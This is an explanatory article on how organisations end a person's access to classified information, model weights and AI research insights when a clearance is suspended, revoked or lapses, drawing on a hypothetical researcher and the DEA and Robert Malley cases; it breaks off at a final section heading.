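# Removing access to sensitive AI research and model weights when a person's security status changes

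## Clearances, access lists and sensitive AI material

A security clearance is a government's formal decision to trust a person with classified information up to a given level. Private companies, including those that build advanced AI systems, make similar but less formal decisions about which staff may handle secrets. Both kinds of employer sometimes suspend a clearance while they look into a problem, revoke it after an investigation, move the person to other work, or dismiss them. The decision can take a minute, but ending the person's contact with the material takes longer because it reaches them through accounts, doors, mailing lists, meetings and conversations, which different people control.

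Dana, a hypothetical researcher, works at an AI company that does some of its work under a government contract. At noon on a Tuesday, the agency's security office suspends her clearance and phones the company. By 12:30, a guard has taken her badge off the access list for the contract's secure room, and an administrator has closed her account on the servers that hold the company's newest model. At 3:00, a colleague who hasn't heard about the suspension sends the weekly training results to the project mailing list, and Dana receives a copy on her phone. At 5:00, an invitation to Thursday's design review appears in her calendar. That evening, she still has the results and the invitation, is still in two chat channels, and remembers well a training method she helped develop in March.

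### Eligibility, access and need to know

People use "clearance" loosely to cover eligibility, need to know and access, which are separate things. *Executive Order 12968*, which President Bill Clinton signed in August 1995, sets out the basic American scheme. *Eligibility* is the official finding, normally after a background investigation, that a person may receive classified information up to some level. *Need to know* is a judgement that the person requires specific information to do a lawful piece of government work. The order leaves that judgement to an "authorized holder", someone who already has the information and may work far from the security office. *Access* is the ability to read, hear, enter or copy the material. Under the order, an employee may have access only with eligibility, a need to know and a signed nondisclosure agreement.

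Eligibility, need to know and access can each exist without the other two. Suppose an agency runs a classified project to test AI models. An analyst elsewhere in the agency holds a Top Secret clearance but works on shipping, so she has only eligibility. An engineer just hired to repair the project's testing software needs the test results for his work, but his background investigation will take months more and he has no account, so he has only need to know. A third person left the project in the spring and his clearance has since lapsed, but nobody closed his account, so he has only access. The order forbids this, but he will be able to open the project's folder until an administrator removes his access.

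The order also directs agencies to terminate access when an employee no longer needs it, even if nobody doubts that employee. A routine transfer should therefore end the same access as a scandal would. An agency that clears someone for a one-time project must set a date or event at which the eligibility expires. Temporary access above a person's own level may last no more than 180 days, and a written record must identify the information it covers. Ordinary access has no such expiry date or event, so somebody has to notice when the person no longer needs it.

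Agencies must generally accept one another's eligibility decisions, and eligibility at a higher level includes the levels below it. This spares people repeated investigations, but it also makes access harder to remove. A person can have accounts and badges in several buildings based on a single decision, and an agency that reverses the decision may not control all of those accounts and badges.

### Access lists and distribution lists

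An access list is a record of who may open a system, a room, a file store or a compartment (a body of material with its own list of named people allowed to see it). When someone scans a badge or types a password, the lock or server checks the list for that person's name before it opens. Once an administrator removes the name, the person's next attempt should fail, even if no colleague has heard about the removal.

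A distribution list records the people to whom others send material or whom they invite to discuss it. The sender acts without waiting for a request from the recipient. Dana's colleague typed one address, and forty people, including Dana, received the training results. Dana hadn't requested them, so there was no request to check. Any check on whether she should receive them had to happen earlier, when someone drew up the list, or depend on the sender's own judgment.

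In the United States, the order in the Federal Register requires people who hold classified information to verify that a prospective recipient has eligibility and a need to know before they share anything, and to challenge requests that look ill-founded. This rule is workable when a stranger asks for a document, but it is hard to follow with a mailing list, which is convenient because the sender doesn't have to think about each recipient every time.

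An out-of-date entry on an access list does harm only if the person uses it, and a well-run door or server logs who came in. Someone wrongly left on a distribution list, however, receives new material every week without doing anything. There is no refused login for a security officer to notice, and the recipient may not realise that she should no longer be getting the material.

Many everyday tools both control access to material and deliver it. Membership of a chat channel lets a person open the channel's history and also sends each new message to her phone. An email can carry a file or only a link to it. Dana's colleague attached the file, so she has a copy. If he had sent a link to a guarded server instead, the server would have checked her name when she clicked and refused her access, and she would have learned only what the covering note revealed.

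Usually no single office controls a person's access to sensitive AI material. The security office decides whether the person is eligible. Human resources records who works for the organisation, in which team and until what date. The owners of each system and building enforce the security office's decision through the access lists they keep. Colleagues also send the person material.

These offices' records on the same person can legitimately differ. The 1995 order separates decisions about eligibility from decisions about hiring, retention and other personnel matters. Dana can therefore lose her clearance and keep her job, and on Tuesday evening the human resources record will correctly show her as a current employee in her usual team. A file store that takes its list of users from that record will still let her in. When someone resigns, human resources may have the leaving date while the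 security office still lists a valid clearance.

### Model weights and algorithmic insights

How much an organisation can take back also depends on what the person had. The two kinds of AI material that matter most here are model weights and algorithmic insights. Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model. They are stored in files, and anyone with a copy can run the model if they have suitable computers and know the model's structure, which a thief may be able to infer from the weights. Algorithmic insights are the techniques and design knowledge that make AI systems better or cheaper, such as a new way to clean training data or a method for improving a model after its main training.

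Model weights are easier to guard than research. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024), a study that drew on interviews with 32 security and AI experts, gives two reasons. First, the files for the most advanced models are terabytes in size, which makes unauthorised copying easier to monitor or prevent. Second, although staff and customers use the weights constantly, most of them never need to read the file, because they send questions to the model through an interface while the weights stay on the server.

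The size of the model files helps protect them only if the company also limits and monitors connections out of the building. Sending two terabytes over a steady connection of 100 megabits per second takes about 44 hours, which gives a security team a fair chance of noticing. Over a data-centre link of 10 gigabits per second, the same transfer takes under half an hour. The company also cannot keep the files offline, because customers expect the model to be available at all hours. RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly.

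Even so, removing Dana's access to the weights has a clear endpoint, because only a small number of servers are involved. An administrator closes her accounts on them, ends any active sessions and checks the logs for large transfers.

There is no such short list of places for insights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a sequel from the same organisation, reports that they are held in code, documents, messages, management slides and the minds of staff, often in several of these at once. Its example is a training recipe that exists as a program, as an internal write-up and as something its developers know. A thief could take the program, steal the write-up or get one of the developers to talk. An administrator ending Dana's access to the recipe can deal with the code repository, the document store, the chat history and any copy on her laptop,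 but cannot remove what she remembers.

More people also need access to the insights than to the weights. A small team may keep some insights to itself, but engineers and operations staff often have to know a technique to apply it. RAND made a similar point about a model's architecture (its structure before training). An engineer can memorize the architecture and leave with it, and many more employees have to know it than need to read the weights.

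Brass-Gershovich and colleagues saw no strong correlation between the strategic value of an insight and how easy it is to defend. Participants in their workshop thought that the attention mechanism of the transformer, the design behind modern language models, was compact enough to leak through an overheard telephone call or a chat at a party. This is the judgement of 20 invited experts rather than a count of actual leaks, and leaks of that sort would probably be very hard to count.

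The contrast between research insights and model weights has exceptions. Some insights are large. A purpose-built training pipeline may run to tens of thousands of lines of code, and a person who wants to take it must copy it, much as with weights. Weights can also reveal some of the techniques used to produce them. The difficulty of removing access depends mostly on whether a person can take the material without making a copy.

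A stolen weights file gives the thief one working model immediately, while a group with enough computing power, data and skilled engineers can apply a stolen insight to every model it builds afterwards. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues therefore regard certain insights as in some respects more valuable than any single model.

Removing access still helps protect insights. Dana will remember the March method, but she will no longer receive new material, and the field moves quickly. For language models evaluated between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. Some insights keep their value for years and others for only weeks. The Tuesday email is therefore a more serious failure than it looks, because it carried the newest results. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, who grade protection in five security levels,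 put the most emphasis on dividing the work well before any removal, so that fewer people ever hold a complete insight. If Dana had known only her own part of the March method, her memory of it would be less of a concern now.

### Company property and classified information

Most model weights and laboratory research belong to companies and are not classified, so clearance rules do not govern them by default. *Executive Order 13526* (Obama, 2009) sets four requirements for classifying information. An official with classification authority must make the decision. The US government must own or control the information, or the information must have been produced by or for the government. The subject must fall within a set list of categories. Finally, the official must judge that disclosure could reasonably be expected to damage national security, and be able to identify or describe the damage.

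Advanced AI research could well meet the subject-matter condition, since the list includes scientific and technological matters relating to national security. The ownership and control condition is the usual obstacle. A model that a company trains for its own purposes and with its own money does not ordinarily meet it, no matter how dangerous misuse of the model might be. The order also bars officials from classifying basic scientific research that has no clear relation to national security, or any information when there is significant doubt about the need to classify it.

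If a contractor or grantee doing government work produces something that it believes needs classification, it must protect the material and promptly pass it to the responsible agency, which has 30 days to decide whether to classify it. One company can therefore hold both classified and unclassified sensitive material, and one employee can work with both. The clearance rules covered Dana's badge for the secure room but not her account on the weights servers, which the company chose to close. It could lawfully have left that account open, or closed it months earlier while she still held her clearance.

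The companies treat sensitive AI material as their own property and protect it with their own controls. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, counted its models among the proprietary information that outsiders or its own employees might expose. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that Meta keeps its Superintelligence Lab in a building closed to other staff, where even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit. Anthropic told the Financial Times that it runs strict vetting, access controls and monitoring for insider risk. This is the company's own description, and it leaves open how quickly any of these controls respond when the company stops trusting someone.

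Other laws can still restrict access to unclassified models, as export controls did in June 2026. According to Homeland Security Newswire's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic on 12 June that it would need an export licence to release two models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, to any foreign person, including one inside the United States. The rule applied based on nationality, and no employee had lost a clearance or come under suspicion. Anthropic could not screen its users by nationality, so it suspended access to both models worldwide, including for its own foreign staff. The department lifted the controls on 30 June, after two weeks of negotiation, and Anthropic began to restore access.

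## What suspension and revocation change

A *suspension* temporarily removes a person's clearance eligibility while officials look into adverse information. It is not a finding of guilt and does not itself end the person's employment. A *revocation* removes eligibility after that inquiry ends, and the person can usually appeal. The Department of State Office of Inspector General's *Special Review of the Department of State's Handling of the Security Clearance* (2024) calls suspension an "interim measure" and says revocation may follow if restoring the clearance "is not clearly consistent" with national security.

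US agencies judge these cases by the same adjudicative guidelines, SEAD 4, which the Director of National Intelligence issued in December 2016. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Procedures for Determining Eligibility for Access to Classified Matter* (2016), which binds the Energy Department and its contractors, describes what officials weigh under them. They consider how serious and recent the conduct was, the person's age at the time, whether the person has changed since, and whether someone could use the conduct to pressure them. Officials must resolve any remaining doubt in favour of national security. An employer who hears that someone has lost a clearance therefore learns that the government has a doubt about that person, but not necessarily that the person did something wrong.

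A *denial* is the refusal of a first application. Energy Department officials grant or deny an applicant's clearance, and reinstate or revoke an existing one. After a denial there is usually no access to remove, unless the applicant already had temporary access to classified material.

### Changes that need not involve suspicion

*Administrative withdrawal* ends eligibility without a finding against the person, typically because the job no longer requires a clearance. The Energy Department may also administratively withdraw the clearance of someone who refuses to answer security questions or take a required polygraph test. It does the same when a person facing a serious criminal charge chooses to drop out of the review. A record marked "administratively withdrawn" therefore doesn't show whether the person changed jobs or lost the clearance for one of these other reasons.

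A person can also lose the need to know particular material while remaining eligible for it, as in a routine transfer between projects. Leaving the employer ends the need to know any material connected with the job.

| Change | Who decides | When it takes effect | What must happen to access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspension | An authorised security official or senior manager | Immediately | Classified access stops while the inquiry continues |
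| Revocation | An authorised official or, at the Energy Department, sometimes an administrative judge | On the decision, which becomes final when appeals end | Classified access stops, or stays off if a suspension came first |
| Denial | The officials who decide applications | On the decision | Classified access never starts, and any temporary access stops |
| Administrative withdrawal | The agency's security officials | When they withdraw eligibility | Classified access stops |
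| Loss of need to know | A supervisor or whoever holds the material | When the work ends | Access to that material stops, though eligibility may continue |
| Leaving the employer | The employee or the employer | On the last working day, or earlier if the employer chooses | All access that came with the job stops |

### Time limits and duties to notify

The Energy Department's procedure has the clearest public timetable. When damaging information about a person arrives, the local security director tries to resolve it quickly, for instance by interviewing them. If that fails, the director recommends suspension to the manager, the senior federal official responsible for the site. If the information points to an immediate threat, or is so serious that these first steps are impractical, the director can go straight to the manager.

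The manager then has two working days to approve the suspension, let access continue, or take some other action. If the recommendation arrives on a Friday afternoon, the manager may not decide until Tuesday, and the person keeps their access in the meantime.

Once the manager approves a suspension, the department must immediately send written notice to the person, the employer, any other Energy Department office with an interest in the clearance, and any other agency known to have granted the person access. It must also update its clearance database. From then on, the person may not have access to classified material or special nuclear material (plutonium and certain kinds of uranium), or enter unescorted any area that requires the clearance.

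The duty to tell other agencies applies only "if known", so if the Energy Department has no record of a person's badge at another agency, nobody will notify that agency. The suspension rule also sets no deadline in hours for an administrator to close an account or reprogram a lock. The department last amended this rule in July 2024, and that version was still in force on 9 July 2026.

Revocation takes far longer. After a suspension, the manager has 10 days to propose a formal review, and headquarters has 30 days to act on it. The manager then has 30 days to deliver a letter setting out the concerns. The person has 20 days to ask for a hearing, which must begin within 60 days of the hearings office receiving the request. The judge has 30 days after receiving the transcript to decide and 15 more to send out the decision, which the manager then has 10 days to pass on. Together, these steps can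 take up to 205 days, not counting extensions, transcript preparation, or an appeal. During that time, the suspension may be the only thing keeping the person away from classified material.

Many cases never reach revocation. According to the Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General's *Report of Investigation of the Actions of Former DEA Leadership* (2017), the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) suspended or revoked the clearances of 32 people between January 2008 and early April 2015. Only one of them went through both steps. The agency's security manager explained that most employees retire or leave after a suspension because they know that few clearances are restored. Suspension is therefore often the last decision in a case, even if security staff treat it as a formality before revocation.

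A different rule, 32 CFR part 117, governs companies that do classified work. Jones's *When Continuous Vetting Flags Your Cleared Employee* quotes the July 2025 edition, which requires a contractor to "immediately deny access to classified information" when notified of an employee's denial, revocation or suspension. This applies wherever the employee is working. Most notices concern a suspension, for which the Defense Department's threshold is a "serious question" about the person's ability or intent.

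The contractor's duty begins when it receives the notice. If an official suspends an engineer on Monday evening and the company hears on Tuesday morning, the engineer can work with classified files overnight without the company breaking this rule. Even an "immediate" duty can therefore leave access open for any length of time, depending on how quickly the government sends the notice. In Dana's case, the agency sensibly phoned.

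### Sensitive material that is not classified

The contractor rule covers only classified information. As Jones points out, it creates no duty about pay, reassignment or dismissal, and the company makes those decisions. The company also decides what happens to Dana's account on the weights servers.

The company may have to decide what access to remove with very little information. The Energy Department must give the suspended person the reasons in general terms, but its rule doesn't require the employer's notice to include them. The company could learn that a researcher's clearance is suspended without learning whether the concern is unpaid debts or contact with a foreign intelligence service. Closing every account would be excessive if the concern is debt, but letting the researcher keep access to the weights could be disastrous if it is foreign contact. Temporarily restricting access to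 the most valuable material while the company asks questions seems the most reasonable response.

Agencies differ on whether suspending a clearance automatically ends access to their own unclassified material. Every DEA employee must hold a clearance, and by agency policy it also gives access to the DEA's own sensitive information. When the DEA suspends a clearance, it notifies the employee by letter that access to classified information, DEA sensitive material and DEA computer systems has stopped. The State Department decides separately whether a suspended employee may use its unclassified network.

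The DEA's arrangement is simpler because one decision covers everything, including the file store. But it can take away access to material that has little to do with the doubt about the person, and leave an employee unable to do any work. The State Department's approach allows a more proportionate response, but it requires a second decision, which someone has to make promptly and pass on to the right people.

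Since 2024, the Energy Department has also applied its eligibility procedure to people in "sensitive positions", jobs in which someone could do material harm to national security, whether or not the work involves classified information. A researcher at one of the department's contractors might therefore face a formal eligibility decision without ever having worked with classified information. The department must first designate the position as sensitive, so the change does not apply to ordinary jobs at private AI companies.

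### The Drug Enforcement Administration case

All these rules assume that everyone knows who has the authority to change a person's status, which was not the case at the DEA in 2015.

A DEA special agent, whom the Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General called by the pseudonym Grant Stentsen, had admitted serious misconduct to the agency's internal investigators. He had let his girlfriend, who had a criminal conviction, into a DEA office and its drug evidence room after hours, and had let her listen to recorded phone calls of people under investigation.

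The misconduct office opened its case in August 2013 but didn't tell the security office. It had long chosen which cases to pass on, and as recently as 2010 it referred findings under only 8 of the agency's 135 offence codes. The security office learned about Stentsen in October 2014, when it received the results of a routine background check that employees undergo every five years. A specialist compared what he had told the background investigators with his earlier admissions and found that they conflicted.

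That month, the specialist recommended suspending his clearance and then revoking it, because a suspension would avoid the delays of a revocation. A DEA suspension takes effect immediately, and the employee can't appeal it. But the security manager did not suspend the clearance until 24 March 2015, about five months after the recommendation, once the agency's lawyers had reviewed the paperwork. Any estimate of the exposure window that starts with the manager's signature leaves out those months.

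On 27 March, the manager's supervisor, acting chief inspector Herman Whaley, called and told him to restore Stentsen's clearance. Whaley thought Stentsen deserved punishment, possibly dismissal, but did not consider him a threat to national security. Whaley had not asked why the security office had acted, and he assumed it had relied only on the misconduct file. He later told the inspector general that he would have let the suspension stand if he had known about the conflicting statements. The manager said he had offered to brief Whaley during the call and Whaley had declined.

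The manager restored the clearance the same morning. He told his staff to restore Stentsen's computer access and informed the lawyers, human resources and Stentsen's supervisors. Whaley had meanwhile spoken to the acting head of human resources, whose staff held back the letters they were preparing about Stentsen's employment.

Whaley had no authority to do this. The Justice Department's security officer, who works outside the DEA, had delegated the power over DEA clearances to the security manager and to nobody above him. The 1995 order on access to classified information also requires appropriately trained staff to judge eligibility, and Whaley had no formal training in the adjudicative guidelines. The manager believed the instruction came from the DEA's head, Michele Leonhart. The inspector general found that Whaley had made the decision, but that Leonhart had acquiesced in it and shared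 responsibility.

The security manager had the legal power over Stentsen's status, but the DEA's head appointed him, Whaley supervised him, and his career depended on both of them. He thought the instruction was wrong, but neither illegal nor immoral, so he followed it. Most of the DEA employees whom the inspector general interviewed misunderstood the delegation of this power. Even the deputy chief counsel thought the agency's leaders could overrule the manager. The specialist who had drafted the suspension believed, correctly, that they could not, but the manager hung up on her when she questioned the order.

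The official who ordered access restored had the authority to do so and used the usual channels, so neither better software nor an administrator checking a list of authorised officials would have caught the mistake. A useful safeguard would have to apply earlier, for example by requiring written reasons for any reversal and sending a copy to someone outside the manager's chain of command.

In this case, someone outside the DEA learned of the reversal largely by luck. On 15 April, with a review of the DEA's security programme about to begin, the manager told the Justice Department's security officer what had happened. He later said that he would otherwise have had no reason to do so. The security officer suspended the clearance again on 17 April, three weeks after it was restored, and eventually revoked it. In March 2016, while Stentsen was appealing against the revocation, the DEA dismissed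 him for the underlying misconduct.

The security officer also wrote to four security managers in the department, reminding them that they had authority over clearances and should bring any concerns to him. The DEA's manager doubted that this would help, since he still answered to the same superiors. The inspector general went further and recommended that security managers report only to the security officer on clearance decisions. Senior officials who disagreed with a decision could take their objections to the security officer.

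The case suggests that little prevented a manager from interfering. It is not evidence that managers often do, because Stentsen was the only one of the 32 employees whose clearance the DEA restored after suspending it.

### Two hard cases

Suppose Dana comes to work on Wednesday, still suspended. The contractor rule allows this, and her company may think it fair, since nobody has yet established that she did anything wrong. She can attend an unclassified meeting and write unclassified code. But if a colleague from the government project tells her a classified test result over lunch, he breaks the rules, even though she hasn't entered a locked area or used a protected server. Keeping her at work safely depends on her colleagues knowing that she is no longer eligible for classified access, but the Energy Department's list of people to notify doesn't include them.

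Employers handle the interval differently. The DEA places an employee whose clearance is suspended on leave or limited duty and proposes an unpaid suspension from work, for which it must give 30 days' notice. After his clearance was suspended a second time on 17 April, Stentsen went onto limited duty on 29 April and unpaid suspension on 26 May, and he remained an employee until the following March. The State Department let its special envoy for Iran do unclassified work for about two months in 2023 before placing him on leave. "Suspended" in a personnel file may therefore refer to a clearance, a job or a disciplinary penalty, and an administrator who has to close accounts needs to know which.

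Suppose that another researcher, Tomas, finishes his part of the government contract and his clearance lapses. Nobody suspects him of anything, and his company would trust him with its most valuable secrets. He must still lose his access to classified material, because he has neither the eligibility nor the need to know that the 1995 order requires. He can keep his account on the company's own weights servers if his new work requires it.

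Legally, Tomas should have no more access to the classified files than Dana does, but in practice he may keep his access for longer. The Energy Department must send immediate written notices for suspensions, and the sentence Jones quotes from the contractor rule lists denial, revocation and suspension but not a lapse. Nobody calls the company when Tomas's clearance lapses. Because everyone trusts him, his badge may keep opening the secure room unless the contract's end date prompts someone to check the access lists.

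## Taking a person off distribution lists

Closing someone's account stops her from opening a file store, but it doesn't stop a colleague from sending her the file, as Dana's colleague did with the training results. He could also have described the results to her in person or forwarded them to her private address. Often only the sender can prevent this kind of sharing, and he has no reason to unless he knows that her status has changed.

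The fullest public account of this problem concerns Robert Malley, the Biden administration's special envoy for Iran, whose clearance the State Department suspended in April 2023. At the request of several senators, the Department of State Office of Inspector General interviewed 20 officials and read internal messages to find out what happened after the suspension. The office did not examine whether the suspension was justified. It also did not interview Malley, partly to avoid interfering with other investigations, so its account relies on records and what the people around him remembered.

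### The State Department's procedure

A suspension starts with the director of the personnel security office in the Bureau of Diplomatic Security, the department's security and law enforcement arm. The director's staff prepare a letter to the employee and a memorandum that records the grounds. The suspension takes effect when the director signs.

Before anyone tells the employee, a security official emails a small group. It includes the executive director who runs administration in the employee's bureau, the bureau's security officer, and the offices responsible for personnel and intelligence. The official attaches a copy of the letter and warns the recipients not to tell the employee. Supervisors and colleagues don't receive the email, though the executive director may brief those who need to know.

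The security official then arranges a meeting with the employee and hands over the letter, which names the adjudicative guidelines at issue but gives no details of the adverse information. The employee gives up their badge and diplomatic passport and gets a new badge for people without a clearance, who need an escort in any classified area.

The access restriction memorandum comes last and goes to the executive director. It has two forms. Under the "typical" form, the employee can still use OpenNet, the department's unclassified network. OpenNet carries ordinary email and "sensitive but unclassified" material, such as internal deliberations and law enforcement information, which the department must protect from public disclosure. Under the "no systems access" form, the employee may not use any department network. Staff use the typical form unless the official in charge specifies the other.

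Both forms also list steps to keep the employee from seeing or hearing classified material, even by accident. Staff should, within 24 hours, change the combination of every classified safe the employee can open. Someone should also "discreetly" brief the employee's supervisor and coworkers.

The security office can't issue the memorandum until the employee has the letter, so if the letter is late, colleagues are usually briefed late too. The order matters because a colleague who hears on Monday might let something slip before the security official arrives on Tuesday, and the employee would then have a night with working accounts and a motive to use them. The department therefore can't safely close the gap between the signature and the notice by telling colleagues first, and has to deliver the letter quickly instead.

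The inspector general cited written procedures from July and October 2023, so the versions in force that April may have differed in detail.

### The Malley case

Malley was a political appointee who held a Top Secret clearance and reported directly to the Secretary of State, Antony Blinken. The personnel security office received adverse information about him in late March or early April 2023. The director signed the suspension on the morning of Friday, 21 April, and meant the letter to reach Malley that day.

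The employee usually goes to the bureau's headquarters in Virginia, and a security official then takes them to a badge office in another building. Security officials told the inspector general that other employees can easily see what is happening. To spare Malley that embarrassment, officials planned to meet him at the department's main building instead. Two officials waited there all day for permission to hand over the letter, because a superior wanted senior leaders to hear about the suspension first. Malley received the letter on Saturday.

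At 3:10 on Friday afternoon, a White House official emailed Malley's deputy about a secure phone call due to start at 3:15. The deputy replied at 3:14 that Malley would call in. Badge records show that at 1:58 Malley had entered the controlled office where he would have taken the call, and that he was in the building until 4:53. The deputy said that Malley usually joined such calls. But neither the department nor the National Security Council had a record of who took part, and the inspector general could not confirm that Malley did.

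On Saturday, the department issued the "no systems access" memorandum, as it usually did for suspensions on similar grounds. It reversed part of this decision four days later, on 26 April, when Carlos Matus, a senior security official, approved a request to restore Malley's email. Matus thought the risk was low. Kamala Lakhdhir, who managed the department's internal coordination, had made the request so that Malley could tell his team and foreign counterparts that he was on leave. She also expected him to keep talking to the families of Americans detained in Iran, and worried that he would use a personal account if his work email stayed off.

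The inspector general found the worry about personal email a questionable reason, since department policy already prohibited using personal email as the main way to do official business. The department disputed this reading of its policy. Matus also said he had not considered the sensitive but unclassified material on the network when he restored the account. He was thinking about classified information, which OpenNet isn't supposed to hold.

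Malley then worked for about ten weeks by email, away from the main building. Nobody had decided what he was allowed to do. The Secretary's chief of staff assumed that the lawyers or one of three other officials had done so. One of those three, the under secretary for management, believed that the deputy secretary or the chief of staff had decided. The deputy secretary thought that the chief of staff, Blinken and the security bureau had. Malley had little supervision before his suspension, and he had even less afterwards because Blinken, who had known him for years, had stepped back from dealing with him.

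Most of Malley's colleagues didn't know about the suspension. Several had heard, and believed, that he was on personal leave. His deputy learned of it from Malley himself and asked the department for guidance. The department told the deputy to keep it to himself for privacy reasons. Foreign and American officials kept asking the deputy why Malley was included in some discussions and not others, which he couldn't explain. The deputy began to blind-copy Malley on emails so that the other recipients wouldn't see Malley's name.

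On 25 May, Victoria Nuland, the under secretary for political affairs, included Malley on an email about talking points for Blinken. She was standing in for the deputy secretary and worked with Malley on Iran, but nobody had told her about the suspension. She and several others learned of it from news reports that summer. Another senior employee happened to tell Lakhdhir that he was about to raise a classified proposal with Malley, and she had to tell him about the suspension to stop him. Malley also attended a private dinner with American and foreign officials, some of whom were upset when they later learned of the suspension.

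On 29 June, the department placed Malley on unpaid leave and told him to stop work. Officials had expected a short suspension but now accepted that it would be longer.

The inspector general found no evidence that Malley dealt with classified matters after 22 April, or that restoring his email gave him classified information. Staff did keep him informed about secure calls and meetings with agencies including the CIA. He could not join the calls, but the messages about them probably contained sensitive information.

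Some press reports went further. According to the Associated Press' *Suspension of security clearance for Iran envoy did not follow protocol*, the department's deviations from its procedure let Malley access classified meetings. The Washington Free Beacon's *'Significant Confusion,' 'Lack of Supervision,' and 'Delayed Notification'* relayed a claim from people at a closed briefing for congressional staff that the department had let him take part in classified activities after the suspension. Some of them also said that his deputy had not been told, but the inspector general wrote that Malley himself told the deputy. The inspector general's written findings are better evidence than recollections of a briefing. They indicate that the department missed a chance to keep him off one classified call and left an avoidable risk in place for ten weeks, but they do not identify a leak.

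### The argument for telling senders

The argument that colleagues must be told goes roughly like this:

1. Anyone who holds classified material must check that a recipient is eligible before sharing it.
2. People rarely check a colleague they work with every week, because they rely on what they already know about him.
3. If a suspended person keeps his job and title, his colleagues may see nothing to make them think again.
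4. Much of what they share travels by conversation, telephone or email, where no lock or server checks whether the recipient is still eligible.
5. Unless somebody tells them, they will therefore go on sharing what they shared before.

Nuland's email is good evidence for the point about familiar colleagues. She was one of the department's most senior officials and worked closely with Malley, but neither fact gave her any warning. The belief that he was on leave also did some harm, since people assume a colleague on leave is still trusted. Some employees who were unsure of his status thought it important to keep him informed, even if that meant secretly copying him in.

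The department replied that its rules generally forbid people to discuss classified information outside designated spaces, so the risk of anyone sharing it with Malley was low. This is a fair point, because after 22 April he could enter those spaces only with an escort, and a colleague who told him a secret by telephone or at dinner would have broken a rule that applied regardless of the suspension. The rule may partly explain why the inspector general found no classified disclosure. But the senior employee with the classified proposal came close enough to making one that Lakhdhir stepped in, and the rule doesn't cover unclassified material, which is most of what an AI company wants to protect. Engineers discuss such material at their desks and in chat channels, and a company that wanted similar protection would have to create its own rule about where they may discuss it.

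An employer should take a suspended person off distribution lists even though he knows about the suspension and can refuse the material. The employer should ask him to refuse it, and an honest person often will. But he can't refuse an email before it arrives or unhear a test result. If he stayed on the lists, the employer would also be relying on the judgement of someone it has just decided it may not be able to trust.

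An employer can avoid much of the problem by sending the person home. The person then misses meetings and lunches, and colleagues can see that something has changed. The State Department usually does something similar. A personnel official told the inspector general that bureaus rarely ask to keep a suspended employee in the same job, and that such requests are hard to grant because they imply the job never needed a clearance. Leave doesn't stop friends from work from calling, though. It is also expensive for the employer and hard on someone who may turn out to have done nothing wrong.

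### The privacy objection

The State Department objected to telling colleagues about a suspension mainly on privacy grounds. It said it must consider the Privacy Act, the federal law on how agencies handle records about individuals, when deciding whether and how to share that news. It also said it already notifies all supervisors.

This objection has merit even apart from the law. Colleagues who hear of a suspension are likely to assume the worst before the investigation ends. If officials later restore the clearance, the person still has to work with people who remember the rumours.

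The inspector general agreed that privacy matters but pointed out that security officials routinely tell a suspended employee's supervisor about the suspension, and sometimes others, such as a deputy, to prevent accidental disclosure. If the department can do this, the Privacy Act evidently allows some notice. The claim that supervisors are told was also wrong in this case, because Nuland had been Malley's nominal supervisor for a significant period and nobody told her. The inspector general asked for notice only in the rare cases where a suspended employee stays in the same job.

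A middle course would be to tell colleagues about the restriction but not the reason for it. The department's memorandum comes close to this when it calls for a discreet briefing. Dana's manager might write to her project: "Dana isn't working on the government contract at the moment. Please don't send her contract material or discuss it with her. She is still working on the data pipeline. If you're unsure about something, ask me."

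A notice like this would have solved some of the problems in the Malley case. Nuland would have known to ask before including him, and the senior employee would have taken his proposal elsewhere without Lakhdhir having to catch him in time. The deputy already knew about the suspension, but he needed a list of permitted work and something he could say to people who asked, and the notice would have given him both. The notice wouldn't have reached the foreign officials at the dinner, and it probably shouldn't have.

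If the company sends the notice only after suspensions, everyone will soon learn what it means, however bland the wording, and it won't protect the person's privacy. The company should send the same notice whenever anyone leaves a project. If a department sends twenty a year and only one follows a suspension, a reader who knows nothing else has little reason to think Dana was suspended. This would also help with Tomas, whose clearance lapsed without anyone calling the company, because his colleagues would get a notice when he finished his part of the contract.

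This works less well for prominent people. No wording could have hidden the significance of a notice that the special envoy for Iran was not to receive classified information about Iran. When someone can't do their job without the restricted material, colleagues will guess the reason, and leave may protect the person's privacy better than a notice.

The person's privacy also depends on who else is told about the change. According to CBS News' *Pentagon revokes security clearance of former Air Force chief*, the Pentagon revoked the clearance of Frank Kendall, a former Air Force secretary, in August 2026 and alleged that he had disclosed classified information about Air Force One to the media. The public learned of both the decision and the accusation, although Kendall's former colleagues needed to know only that they should no longer share classified material with him.

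### Where the case stands

The inspector general made five recommendations in September 2024 and closed two of them immediately. The department agreed to follow its standard notice procedure regardless of the employee's position, and it reminded staff that they must report serious misconduct to the inspector general. Senior officials had failed to do so in Malley's case.

The department has since implemented one more of the State Department Office of Inspector General's recommendations, *ESP-24-01-02*, on procedures for political appointees whose clearances are suspended, which was closed by July 2026. Two others were still open after almost two years: *ESP-24-01-03*, to set criteria for choosing between the two access restriction memoranda (as of June 2026), and *ESP-24-01-04*, to tell supervisors and colleagues (as of July 2026). Both had the status "Open Resolved", which means that the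 department has agreed on what to do but has not yet shown that it has done it. To close *ESP-24-01-04*, the department has to provide an analysis of how it will balance privacy against national security.

*State Department to suspend foreign service employees with lapsed security clearances* (Talcott, 2025) reported on an internal memo that places Foreign Service employees with suspended or revoked clearances on indefinite unpaid suspension until a final decision. The change applied to 35 people as of 12 May 2025. Previously, the department had to find them unclassified work, which it described as a management problem. Civil service employees were already subject to unpaid suspension. Because fewer suspended employees stay at work under the new policy, there are fewer people whom colleagues might include on a list by mistake, but a suspension that turns out to be unfounded is much more costly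 for the employee.

Jewish Insider's *Ex-Iran envoy Rob Malley says classified information investigation has been closed* (2025) quotes Malley telling a think-tank audience that the Justice Department had informed his lawyers, after roughly two years, that the investigation was over. He also said nobody ever told him which information he was supposed to have mishandled. The end of the investigation doesn't restore a clearance, which is a separate decision for the State Department, and Jewish Insider reported no such decision. If his account is right, it strengthens the case for keeping the reasons for a suspension private, since he had no specific accusation to answer.

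### What removal has to cover

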